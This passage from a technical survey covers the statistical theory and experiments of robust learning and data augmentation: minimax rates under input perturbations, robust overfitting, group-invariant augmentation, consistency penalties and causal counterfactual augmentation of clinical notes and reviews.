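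The exponent of r comes from a tradeoff between ordinary error and robustness where η crosses 1/2. Suppose that η crosses 1/2 and back within an interval of width h, rising above and falling below it by about h^β. A classifier that ignores the crossing mislabels a stretch of width about h, which adds about h^(β+1) to its ordinary error. A classifier that follows the crossing has an extra boundary, and inputs within r of that boundary can be moved across it, which adds about r to its worst-case error. The two increases are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)), so ignoring narrower crossings gives a lower worst-case error. The condition on α limits how many such crossings there can be.

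With d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, the two terms are n^(−1/2) and r^(3/4). For 10,000 examples, they are equal at a radius of about 0.002. The attack term, r^(3/4), measures how much the attack hurts performance. Even a learner that knew the distribution would incur this term in the worst case, so it does not show that a procedure is inconsistent.

For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner with the best ordinary rate cannot always have the best rate under attack. If r = n^(−1/2) in the same example, the best excess risk under attack is of order n^(−3/8), but a learner with the best ordinary rate achieves only n^(−1/3). Both rates tend to zero, and at a million examples they differ by a factor of only about 1.8, ignoring constants.

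These rates are too slow to be useful for raw images. With d = 3,072 and the same β and α, halving the first term would take about 2^2049 times as much data. Much stronger assumptions give faster rates. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version of the network architecture behind language models. After adversarial training on many related tasks, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it receives N unaltered labelled examples of a new task as part of its input. When both classes have normal distributions, suitable parameters bring its worst-case error on every such task to within about 1/N of the lowest possible, with a constant that depends on the dimension. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, robust prediction needs more of these examples than ordinary prediction.

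### How much the result varies between samples

Central limit theorems describe the random variation around such limits. Kim and Kwon prove two for an attacker whose penalty for each move rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)². Let R_n be the lowest worst-case risk on a random sample of size n, after subtracting the attacker's penalty, and let R be the same quantity for the true distribution.

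By the first theorem, √n (R_n − E[R_n]) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero as n grows. Its variance equals the variance of the optimal potential, a function of the input and label that measures how much the lowest risk would change if that labelled input became slightly more common. Replacing one example changes R_n by at most 1/n, so the standard deviation of R_n is at most 1/(2√n). For 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.005 in any dimension.

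This precision can be misleading, because the theorem shows that R_n is close to its own expected value, which may be far below R. In high dimensions, training inputs of different classes are usually far apart compared with the distance an attacker can move them. A flexible enough classifier can then withstand attacks on nearly all of them, so R_n is close to zero on every sample, even if R is large.

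The second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise to the inputs of both the sample and the true distribution. After this smoothing, R_n varies around R itself. The noise must have a smooth density, and the inputs must not have heavy tails. A user could in principle derive a confidence interval from the theorem, but it would be for the lowest risk on the noisy data rather than the original data.

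Both theorems require a unique optimal potential. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness if each class has a density on a connected region and the best attack does not mix the two classes completely. The robust classifier is then also unique wherever there are data. If the optimal pair of classifier and attack is unique, the whole sequence of optimal pairs for the samples converges to it, not just a subsequence. The optimal attack is unique for any number of classes under the same conditions on the densities.

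Convergence may be very slow. In three or more dimensions, Kim and Kwon bound the expected excess worst-case risk of the learned classifier by a constant times n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the data. For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, n^(−1/d) is still 0.996. The bound improves if the data occupy a lower-dimensional set. For images on a ten-dimensional surface, the factor would be about 0.34.

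None of this applies to an attacker with a hard limit of ε. In their example with three classes at three points, the lowest risk jumps, and the optimal classifiers fail to converge at the point where the three perturbation sets meet.

### Robust overfitting

Neural networks show a large gap between training and test error under attack. Schmidt and colleagues reported it in 2018, and Montasser cites their experiments as evidence that uniform convergence may not be enough to guarantee robust learning. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a CIFAR-10 network they trained adversarially. Researchers call this gap robust overfitting, although many use the term only when accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls.

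Part of the gap may reflect a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied two classes with normal distributions in d dimensions. In that setting, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs at least on the order of √d / log d examples. For d = 3,072, that ratio is about 7, ignoring constants.

Fitting noisy labels too closely is another possible cause. In ordinary regression, a fitted function can pass through every training point while its error still shrinks at the best possible rate. The function follows a good estimate nearly everywhere, with a narrow spike at each training input to reach the noisy label. Few new inputs land on a spike, but an attacker can move an input onto one.

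Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a lower bound for every method that fits each training label to within δ. It adds a third term to the minimax rate for regression, the average over x of

E[ max over training inputs within r of x of (|noise| − δ)² ]

where training inputs with noise below δ count as zero. If δ is large enough, the term is negligible and the method can still be optimal. For an exact fit, δ = 0, and the attacker can choose the noisiest label within reach.

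More data then makes the problem worse, which Peng and Yang call a curse of sample size. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true function is nearly flat, and r = 0.01. With 1,000 examples, about 20 training inputs are within the attacker's reach. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest squared error among them averages about 5 times the noise variance. With 10,000 examples, about 200 are within reach, and the average rises to about 9 times the variance.

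This theorem covers neural networks that fit noisy regression data exactly, including adversarially trained ones. It offers a plausible reason why accuracy under attack might fall late in training, when a network starts to fit the noise. The theorem does not cover classification, and it predicts harm only if the labels are noisy, so it can't explain the whole gap on a data set like CIFAR-10 if nearly all the labels are correct.

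A learner can limit this kind of overfitting by using held-out data to decide how closely to fit, provided that it measures the held-out error under attack. Zhang and colleagues choose the cell size of their classifier this way. In a simulation with 400 examples, using ordinary held-out error instead left many more inputs near a decision boundary as the attack radius grew. They also compared methods on 569 breast tumours described by three features, averaging the test error over attack radii from 0 to 0.08. Their classifier averaged 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network and 8.9% for the better of two nearest-neighbour methods. The advantage over the neural network is small, and three features are far fewer than the thousands of numbers in an image.

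## What changes when the transformations form a group?

Random augmentation failed in the earlier examples mainly where the perturbation sets of opposite classes partly overlapped. Balls partly overlap whenever the classes are close enough, but sets of rotations and reflections don't have to.

### Orbits

The rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. This means that one of them changes nothing, each can be undone by one of the four, and applying two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one. The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group can turn it into. If x′ lies in the orbit of x, then x and x′ have the same orbit, so any two orbits are either identical or disjoint.

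There are 16 black-and-white images of two by two pixels, and quarter-turns sort them into six orbits. A binary classifier that is constant on every orbit can still label the orbits in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the attacker can instead change any one pixel, the perturbation sets overlap, and a chain of single changes leads from any image to any other. A classifier that is constant on every set must then give all 16 images the same label. The same problem arises with balls of any positive radius if the inputs fill a connected region.

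### Random copies and the robust-optimal classifier

Suppose each input's perturbation set is its orbit, and the augmentation samples uniformly from that orbit. With two classes, a classifier that uses both labels within an orbit fails on every example from that orbit, because the attacker can transform the input into one the classifier mislabels. A classifier that gives the whole orbit one label fails only on the examples of the other class. A robust-optimal classifier therefore gives each orbit its more common label.

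Random augmentation leads to the same classifier. The copies spread evenly over the orbit whatever the orientation of the originals, so the classes have the same proportions at every point of the orbit, and the best label is the more common one. The digits 6 and 9, for example, share an orbit if a half-turn changes one into the other. If 60% of the data are sixes and the rest are nines, answering 6 at every angle minimises both objectives, with a worst-case risk of 0.4. Without an attacker, the risk could have been zero. Only ties, such as equal numbers of sixes and nines, are still a problem, as they were with balls.

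The ratio bound for random perturbations also becomes simpler. If a classifier errs anywhere in an orbit of four copies, it errs on at least a quarter of them, so its worst-case risk is at most four times its augmented risk. This holds in any dimension and for any family of classifiers. The group of all rotations has no such constant, because a classifier can be wrong over an arbitrarily narrow range of angles.

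Training on transformed copies doesn't guarantee an invariant classifier, as Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*. In their experiments, the learned invariance could fail on inputs outside the training distribution. Averaging the model's predictions over the group at test time makes the classifier exactly invariant. If the loss is convex and the data distribution is invariant, averaging cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses.

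A vote over the four quarter-turns lowers the ratio bound from four to two, because the vote can be wrong only if at least two of the four predictions are wrong. The bound of two also holds for a vote over all rotations, where the original classifier had no bound. Voting over quarter-turns requires four predictions per input. For continuous groups, the learner can average over only some of the transformations, which introduces sampling error.

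### Lower variance

Augmentation can also make better use of a small sample. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) assume exact invariance, meaning that a transformed example has the same distribution as an original one. If the transformations were quarter-turns, for example, upside-down photographs would have to be as common as upright ones.

Let f be any function of an example X, such as the loss of a fixed classifier, and define its orbit average as

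f̄(x) = E over g of f(gx)

where g is a random member of the group. Under exact invariance, drawing an example is the same as drawing an orbit and then a random member of it. The orbit average is therefore the expected value of f given the orbit, so f̄ and f have the same mean. The variance of f splits into a part between orbits and a part within them:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E over X of Var over g of f(gX)

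Averaging removes the second part. Suppose a classifier mislabels one of the four turns in half of the orbits and three of the four in the other half. Its risk is 1/2, and its loss on a random image has a variance of 0.25. The orbit averages are 1/4 and 3/4, with a variance of 0.0625. With 100 images, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the estimated risk from 0.05 to 0.025, a precision that would take 400 images without averaging. Averaging the loss over each image and just one other randomly chosen turn of it halves the variance to 0.125.

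Chen and colleagues extend this to the learned parameters. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters and a large sample, the variance falls by an amount that depends on how much the gradient of the loss varies within orbits. They also simulated estimating a 100-dimensional mean from normal data whose distribution stays the same when the order of the coordinates is reversed. Averaging the estimate with its reversed copy halved the mean squared error, because each coordinate became the average of two independent measurements. The variance also falls for transformations that don't form a group because they can't be undone, such as crops, if they leave the distribution unchanged.

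The distribution of photographs is rarely exactly invariant, so the orbit average usually has a different mean from f. Chen and colleagues show that the difference is at most the average Wasserstein-1 distance between f(gX) and f(X). This distance is like the ∞-Wasserstein distance used for attacks, except that it measures the average distance that mass moves instead of the longest. In the last example, suppose that averaging overstates the classifier's ordinary risk by 0.02 and leaves the variances unchanged. With n images, the mean squared error of the estimate is 0.25/n without augmentation and 0.0625/n + 0.0004 with it, so augmentation gives the better estimate only up to about 470 images.

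This is a bias only if the user cares about ordinary risk. A user who expects rotated inputs would want them to count.

### Small rotations

Full orbits are often too large to preserve labels, since a 6 is still a 6 after a 20-degree rotation but not after a 180-degree one. Rotations of at most 30 degrees do not form a group, because two in a row can add up to 60 degrees. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) therefore use parts of orbits in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Their transformation sets contain the versions of an image that occur in the data distribution, and they assume that these sets are disjoint.

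Their first theorem shows that the predictors with the lowest worst-case loss are invariant, provided the model family contains every invariant function. A learner can therefore reach the lowest worst-case loss by minimising the ordinary loss among invariant functions, without searching for attacks. Their second theorem shows that robustness does not reduce accuracy if the label probabilities are constant on each transformation set, which is a version of the invariance condition. If every member of each set can also occur in the data, and the loss meets a certain condition, every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant. These theorems do not cover the known examples in which robustness to small pixel changes reduces accuracy, because an input in those examples can belong to several perturbation sets.

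In the experiments, the attacker could rotate a test image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, and tried 775 combinations of the two. The penalty in the table below applies to differences between the predicted probabilities for an image and its copy. The last row gives results for a network whose architecture accounts for quarter-turns, reflections and shifts.

| Training method | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, under attack | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, under attack |
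|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random copies | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random copies and penalty | 96.2% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of ten copies | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten copies and penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Symmetric architecture, random copies | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

Random copies work far better here than random noise did against pixel attacks, probably because this attacker controls only an angle and two shifts instead of 3,072 pixel values. Training on random copies with the penalty gave slightly better results under attack than training on the worst of ten copies, and took much less computation. When trained without rotated copies, the architecture with built-in symmetry under quarter-turns reached only 16.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so this symmetry gave little protection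 against smaller rotations.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images rose with robustness. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the many tilted digits in the data, which fit the assumptions of their second theorem. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.7 points with the best defence. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and disjoint sets. In the experiments, the attacker's ranges overlap, and an image already tilted by 20 degrees can end up at 50. The results also somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because the researchers chose its weight by the accuracy under attack on the test images.

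### Three settings for learning with a group

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, drop the assumption that rotated images are as common as originals. They assume only that every image in the orbit of an original has the original's label. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the question is how many examples a learner needs to bring its ordinary risk below a with high probability. The answer depends on what the model family contains:

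1. In the invariantly realisable setting, some classifier in the family is right on all the originals and all their transformed copies.
2. In the relaxed realisable setting, some classifier is right on all the originals but may be wrong on copies that never occur naturally.
3. In the agnostic setting, every classifier in the family may be wrong on some originals.

Two versions of the VC dimension determine how many examples are needed. The dimension across orbits, V_across, is the largest number of points from different orbits that the family can label in every possible way. The dimension of orbits, V_orbit, is defined the same way, but using only classifiers that are constant on the orbits of those points. V_orbit is at most V_across, which is at most the usual VC dimension V.

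| Setting | Plain augmentation | Examples the best learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantly realisable | Needs about V_across / a | V_orbit / a |
| Relaxed realisable | Can need more than ordinary training | V_across / a |
| Agnostic | Not optimal | V_across / a² |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and in the agnostic setting a is the excess over the lowest risk in the family.

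Augmentation helps in the first setting because one labelled example determines the labels of its whole orbit. The gain can be unlimited. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, the group contains all rotations, and the family contains every possible labelling. Then V is infinite, but a single example is enough because all the inputs share one orbit.

Plain augmentation is still not optimal, because it uses the symmetry of the training inputs but not that of the new input. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from −20 to 20 without zero, and the group flips the sign. Each classifier in the family predicts + on exactly ten of the positive numbers and − everywhere else. The data come only from the ten positive numbers that the true classifier labels −. A learner that has seen five of them must return a member of the family, so it predicts + on ten of the 15 unseen positive numbers. Five of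 these 15 are numbers that the data can include, and the learner mislabels 3.3 of those five on average, a risk of 1/3.

The copies don't help, since every classifier in the family already predicts − on the negative numbers. But a learner that uses the orbit of the new input needs no data. Every classifier predicts − at −7, so an invariant one must also predict − at 7. The optimal learner of Shao and colleagues extends this idea by considering, for each new input, only those labellings of the training inputs and the new input that are constant on orbits.

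### Telling originals from copies

In the relaxed setting, augmentation can do harm. Shao and colleagues give the example of land birds photographed on land and water birds photographed on water. The transformation swaps the background, and the family contains only two classifiers. One predicts "water bird" when the background is water and "land bird" when it is land, and the other does the opposite. A single original photograph is enough to pick the right one. After augmentation, each bird appears once on each background, so both classifiers are wrong on half of the data and the learner has to guess. Even a learner that may return any classifier needs a number of examples that grows with the number of distinct photographs, if it is given only the augmented data and the originals aren't marked.

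How bad this is depends on the objective. An attacker who can change the background defeats both classifiers on every photograph, so neither is robust and the tie is correct. Augmentation does harm here only if backgrounds will stay as they are.

These results also do not fully cover attacks within a ball, which do not form a group. Some of the lower bounds and the learners that examine the new input's orbit extend to other sets of transformations, but Shao and colleagues leave open what plain augmentation can guarantee for those sets.

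### Fitting the copies or penalising disagreement

A consistency penalty preserves the distinction between originals and copies, because the learner fits only the labels of the originals. In the bird example, both classifiers would incur the same penalty, so the learner would choose the one that better fits the originals' labels.

In their 2022 paper on consistency regularisation, Yang and colleagues compare the two methods for linear regression with N examples, d features and noise variance σ². Let k be the number of directions in which the augmentation moves the inputs. If the augmentation preserves labels, the true weights in those directions are zero. With a penalty strong enough to force exact agreement on the copies, the expected excess error is

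(d − k)σ²/N

Fitting the copies gives

(d − k + k′)σ²/N

where k′ lies between 0 and k and depends on the augmentation. With d = 30, k = 25, N = 50 and σ = 1, the penalty gives an error of 0.1, and fitting the copies gives between 0.1 and 0.6.

A single irrelevant feature shows where k′ comes from. Ordinary least squares gives this feature some weight w by fitting noise. If each copy doubles the feature, fitting originals and copies together reduces the weight only to 0.6w. If each copy flips the feature's sign, the two halves of the data cancel and the weight is exactly zero. The penalty makes the weight zero in both cases. Flipping a sign generates a group with two members, whereas doubling belongs to no finite group. This agrees with an exception that Lyle and colleagues found to their warning about augmentation. For linear models with a convex loss, averaging the loss over a full group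 does yield an invariant function. The penalty's advantage in this theorem therefore comes from augmentations that cover orbits only partly or unevenly.

If the augmentation changes labels, the learner should not require exact agreement, so the penalty needs a finite weight λ. Suppose that a relevant feature has variance 1 and each example has one copy, to which the augmentation adds noise of variance 0.5. If the learner fits the copies, the feature's estimated coefficient converges to 0.8 times its true value. With the penalty, it converges to 1/(1 + λ/4) times the true value. This is also 0.8 at λ = 1, but the learner can approach the true value by lowering λ as the sample grows. Yang and colleagues prove in general that the excess error of the penalty tends to zero with the best choice of λ, while fitting the copies leaves a bias.

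They tested both methods on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, measuring only ordinary accuracy. With seven copies per image, plain augmentation reached 69.4%. The penalty reached 70.6% at λ = 5, but only 68.6% at λ = 1 and 68.7% at λ = 20, so it beat plain augmentation only with a suitable weight. The penalty's advantage was largest with one copy per image, at 70.1% compared with 67.9%, and shrank to one percentage point with 15 copies.

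With a single transformation per copy, the penalty gave accuracy 2.1 points higher than fitting the copies did. With ten transformations in a row, it gave lower accuracy, 69.0% compared with 69.7%. Yang and colleagues believe that the penalty was then forcing agreement between images whose true labels differed. They kept λ at 10 throughout, so a smaller weight might have narrowed the gap.

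## Which augmentation protects against a changed correlation?

A classifier that diagnoses patients from their caregiver's writing style can fail at a hospital that assigns patients to caregivers differently. A user worried about this wants a classifier with low worst-environment risk over every possible relationship between caregiver and condition.

### A causal model of clinical notes

Feder and colleagues describe a note with four variables. Y is the patient's condition, C is the caregiver (one of K), X is the note, and X\* is its medical content, meaning everything in it that bears on the condition and does not depend on who wrote it. The condition influences the content, and the content and the caregiver together produce the note. C and Y are also correlated. Each environment therefore has a distribution of the form

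P(Y) · P(X\* | Y) · Q(C | Y) · P(X | X\*, C)

Only Q(C | Y) differs between environments, and it can take any form. The other factors stay fixed, which means assuming that each condition has the same prevalence and looks the same in every environment, and that each caregiver always writes in the same way. Two further assumptions are that the caregiver does not influence the content and that some function e recovers the content exactly from the note, so that X\* = e(X).

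Suppose there are two equally common conditions and two caregivers, and the content is a single symptom that points to the right condition 80% of the time. At the training hospital, the caregiver's style points to the right condition 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the style is right more often (18% of all notes, against 8% for the symptom), so the Bayes classifier for the training hospital uses only the style.

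| Classifier | Risk if style matches condition 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the style | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Follows the symptom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

More notes from the same hospital only make a learner more certain to rely on the style. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) makes the general point that bias from confounding is not a problem of sample size.

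### The unconfounded distribution

The unconfounded distribution is the environment in which C is independent of Y and every caregiver is equally likely. In the example, it is the middle column of the table. Its Bayes classifier has the lowest possible worst-environment risk, a result that Feder and colleagues take from earlier work. The proof has four steps:

1. On this distribution, C is unrelated to both the condition and the content. The note depends only on the content and C, so it gives no information about Y beyond what X\* gives. The classifier h\* that predicts the likeliest condition given e(x) is therefore a Bayes classifier, and it ignores C.
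2. The risk of h\* depends only on how X\* and Y vary together. Their joint distribution is P(Y) · P(X\* | Y) in every environment, so the risk of h\* is the same in all of them.
3. The worst-environment risk of h\* is therefore equal to its risk on the unconfounded distribution.
4. The unconfounded distribution is itself one of the environments. A rival's worst-environment risk is at least its risk there, which is at least the risk of h\*.

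The unconfounded distribution is thus a least favourable distribution for this family, and the user knows in advance what it looks like.

When there are only two conditions to choose between, training on it is also consistent for the worst-environment risk, unless there are ties, meaning notes whose content makes both conditions equally likely. No environment makes any combination of condition, content and note more than K times as likely as the unconfounded distribution does, so a sequence of classifiers that agrees with h\* ever more often on the unconfounded distribution also does so in every environment. A minimising sequence must do this, except on tied notes. A classifier can use the style to break those ties without increasing its risk on the unconfounded distribution, and then be wrong on every tied note in another environment.

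### Copies in every style

The learner has no sample from the unconfounded distribution, but augmentation can imitate one. Let X(c) be the note that caregiver c would have written about a patient. If the learner trains on X(c) for every c, always with the patient's own label, then

augmented risk of h = (1/K) · Σ over c of E[loss(h(X(c)), Y)] = risk of h on the unconfounded distribution

The second equality holds because changing the caregiver alters neither the condition nor the content. The pairs (X(c), Y) therefore have the same distribution as at a hospital where c writes every note, and an equal mixture of K such hospitals has the unconfounded distribution. In the example, a classifier that predicts from the style is right on exactly one of each patient's two copies, so its augmented risk is 0.5. The symptom classifier's augmented risk is still 0.2.

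The copies need the right joint distribution with the labels, which a randomised trial would reveal. A copy does not have to be the exact note that the other caregiver would have written about this patient. A theorem in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows why requiring that would be too much. Suppose that a person's outcome without treatment is a random number u between 0 and 1, and that the outcome with treatment is either u or 1 − u, depending on which of two models is true. Each person gets only one of the two options, so even an unlimited randomised trial gives the same data under both models. No estimate of a person's other outcome can have a mean squared error below 1/12 under both. Augmentation avoids this limit because the loss depends only on the copy and its label.

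### Imperfect copies

For copies that a model has estimated, Feder and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of h on the unconfounded distribution ≤ error of h on the training copies + √(log(1/δ)/N) + d + λ

Here N is the number of patients. The term d is the total variation distance between the copies in a caregiver's style and the notes that caregiver would have written, averaged over caregivers. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of notes. The last term, λ, is the risk of h\* on the copies plus its risk on the unconfounded distribution.

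With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.017. Adding more copies of the same patients does not reduce it, and no amount of data reduces d. The bound applies to a classifier chosen before seeing the data, so the bound for a learned classifier must include an extra term for the size of the classifier family.

The term λ is needed because d compares the notes without their labels. A rewriting model could produce perfectly realistic notes that describe the wrong condition, and d would still be zero. If d compared the notes together with their labels, λ would be unnecessary. The paper's main text gives a smaller λ, which vanishes if the copies and the real notes have the same best classifier, but the proof in the appendix does not support it. The rewriting model sees the label, so it could make the copies easier to classify than real notes, and a low error on the copies would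 then be misleading.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) lists the kinds of medical concept that language models most often omit or add when rephrasing notes. If a model omits the symptom that justified the diagnosis, the rephrased note has the wrong label.

Rewriting that leaves a detectable trace can do harm even if the medical content is intact. Feder and colleagues keep the original text as the copy in its author's style. Suppose that in the two-caregiver example a classifier can tell originals from rewritten notes. The style matches the condition in 90% of the originals but in only 10% of the rewritten notes, because those have the other caregiver's style. A classifier that predicts from style in the originals, and reverses that prediction for rewritten notes, has an augmented risk of 0.1, half that of the symptom classifier. At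 a new hospital every note is an original, so this classifier again predicts from style. The bound does not rule out this failure, because a detectable trace in half of the copies makes d equal to 0.5.

One remedy is to rewrite every note, including into its own author's style, so that all the copies contain the trace. *RATE* (2024) uses a similar idea to measure how an attribute such as sentiment affects a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. It rewrites a text to change the attribute and then rewrites it again to change it back, because the first rewrite may also have altered grammar or tone.

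### Reweighting instead of copying

A learner can also approach the unconfounded distribution without any copies, by giving each training note the weight

P(y) · P(c) / P(y, c)

In the example, a note whose style matches its condition gets a weight of 0.56 and any other note gets a weight of 5. With unlimited data, the weighted risk equals the risk on a distribution where C and Y are independent. On a finite sample, a few heavily weighted notes can dominate it. The bound that Feder and colleagues use for comparison is

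risk of h on the unconfounded distribution ≤ weighted training error + √(2 · d₂ · log(1/δ)/N) + d∞ · log(1/δ)/N

where d₂ is the mean squared weight and d∞ is the largest weight. (Their printed definition has the two distributions the wrong way round, which would keep d₂ finite even under a total correlation.) In the example, d₂ is 2.8. If the style matched the condition 99% of the time, d₂ would be 25, and 10,000 notes would be worth about as much as 400 notes from the unconfounded distribution.

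Imperfect copies cause a bias that remains however large the sample is, while reweighting adds variance that shrinks as the sample grows. Good copies are therefore better for a small sample with a strong correlation, but if the copies are poor, reweighting does better once the sample is large enough.

### What the data must reveal about each caregiver

To write good copies, the learner has to know how each caregiver would describe patients they never saw. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that learns this caregiver's style from the notes alone may treat high blood pressure as part of the style and add it to the notes of healthy patients.

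They address this with auxiliary data M, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, which the learner needs only during training. Their main assumption is strong ignorability. Among patients with the same M, the choice of caregiver must be unrelated to what any caregiver would have written, and every caregiver must have had patients with every value of M. A language model can then rewrite a note in the style of another caregiver's notes about similar patients.

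For clinical notes, a second assumption is that a given caregiver changes the notes of similar patients by the same amount. This assumption comes from the difference-in-differences method in economics. Suppose two similar patients had the same caregiver at first, but different caregivers wrote their discharge summaries. The method takes the change from the second patient's early note to their discharge summary and adds it to the first patient's early note. The result estimates the summary that the caregiver who wrote the second patient's summary would have written for the first patient. The method does this arithmetic on vectors that a language model computes from the notes.

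*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) makes the result less sensitive to errors in the generating model. It adds a weighted correction for those errors to the training loss, together with a penalty for results that vary between environments.

### Experiments with notes and reviews

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on intensive care notes from a Boston hospital and tested them on notes from other institutions. When the task was to find medical conditions in the text, the causal copies raised precision (the share of the classifier's findings that were right) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of true conditions that the classifier found) by more than 8, compared with a model trained without augmentation. Naive copies, which a language model wrote without matched patients or earlier notes, helped less than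 reweighting did.

Another task was to detect personal details that remained in notes after names and addresses had been removed. At the new institution, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9 without augmentation, 66.5 with naive copies, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with causal copies. On notes from the training hospital, naive copies scored highest, so a test there would have favoured the method that scored lowest at the new institution. The new institutions surely differed in more than their assignment of patients, so these results fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

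A second experiment used 1,755 short restaurant reviews to predict whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5. Feder and colleagues selected the data so that mentioning food had a 0.72 correlation with the rating. GPT-4 made the causal copies by rewriting each review as if its author had been more or less concise. To guide the rewriting, it was given reviews with similar ratings that differed in whether they mentioned food.

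| Training method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, data with the changed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive copies | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Copies matched on ratings only | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Causal copies | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Naive augmentation did worse than no augmentation. The causal method used 2,537 copies, compared with 1,000 naive and 926 matched ones, so its lead may be partly due to the larger number of copies. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation* avoids this ambiguity by keeping the augmented data set the same size as the original.

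Feder and colleagues controlled the quality of the copies in a simulation. Each input had 10 useful features and 300 that reflected an attribute with eight possible values. A perfect copy moved the 300 features all the way to another value of the attribute, and a corrupted copy moved them only part of the way. With 600 examples and a strong correlation, training on copies that moved the features only about a fifth of the way still beat the other methods. With more data, reweighting did better than training on those copies, as the bounds suggest. The highest accuracy in that comparison was 0.849, with 1,999 examples and copies that moved the features about 30% of the way. A classifier that uses only the useful features reaches 0.934.

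### Randomising too much

An engineer who doesn't know which attributes are misleading might randomise everything that differs between hospitals. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, show that this can discard useful information. They call each hospital, camera or microphone a domain, and they sort features by whether they are related to the label and whether they vary between domains. For wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the four kinds are:

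| Kind of feature | Related to the label | Varies between domains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | No | The animal itself |
| Noise | No | No | The direction it faces |
| Robust, domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Spurious, domain-dependent | No | Yes | Two trees in the background or three |

A generic augmentation, such as a horizontal flip, randomises only the noise. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious features.

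Gao and colleagues compare the three in a linear regression problem with D training domains and unlimited examples from each. Every domain has p hidden attributes, which the inputs show with some noise, and only q of them affect the label. Let A be the expected excess error of a model that does not use these attributes. The last column of the table gives the bounds for 200 domains with q = 5 and p = 505, where the attributes vary ten times as much as the noise.

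| Augmentation | Expected excess error in new domains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | At least A(1 − D/p) | At least 0.60A |
| Domain-invariant | A, for any D | A |
| Targeted | Falls at least as fast as (log D)/D | At most 0.06A |

Without augmentation, the learner sees only 200 combinations of 505 attributes. It can recognise each camera by irrelevant details and recall its habitat, but this fails at a new camera. More photographs from the same 200 cameras don't help, because the same details always appear with the same habitat. A targeted augmentation breaks the link between these details and the habitat, and leaves only five attributes to learn about.

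The ranking of augmentation methods can change when there are few examples. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation reduced the error, and domain-invariant augmentation was better than generic augmentation or no augmentation when there were few domains.

Gao and colleagues then tested targeted augmentations on three real data sets. For the wildlife photographs, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded its species. For tissue images from different hospitals, they varied the colour of the stain. For bird recordings, they pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and varied the sound levels. For new domains, the table gives accuracy on the tissue images and F1 scores averaged over species on the other two data sets.

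| Data | No augmentation | Best competing method | Backgrounds from anywhere | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, 243 training cameras | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Tissue, 3 training hospitals | – | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |
| Bird calls, 9 training microphones | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Randomising the habitat as well, by pasting onto backgrounds from anywhere, lowered scores by 1.8 points for wildlife and 4.1 points for bird calls. Scores were still higher than with no augmentation, so on real data too much randomisation did less harm than too little.

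These results concern the average error over new domains from the same source as the training domains. The classifier with the lowest average error can differ from the one with the lowest worst-environment risk. In the example with two caregivers, suppose that the style matches the condition 90% of the time at nine hospitals out of ten and 10% of the time at the tenth. A classifier that follows the style has an average risk of 0.18, below the symptom classifier's 0.2, but its risk at the tenth hospital is 0.9. Similarly, a user who expects elephants to stay in the savanna should preserve the habitat in augmented images, while one who fears that this link may break should paste the animals onto every background.

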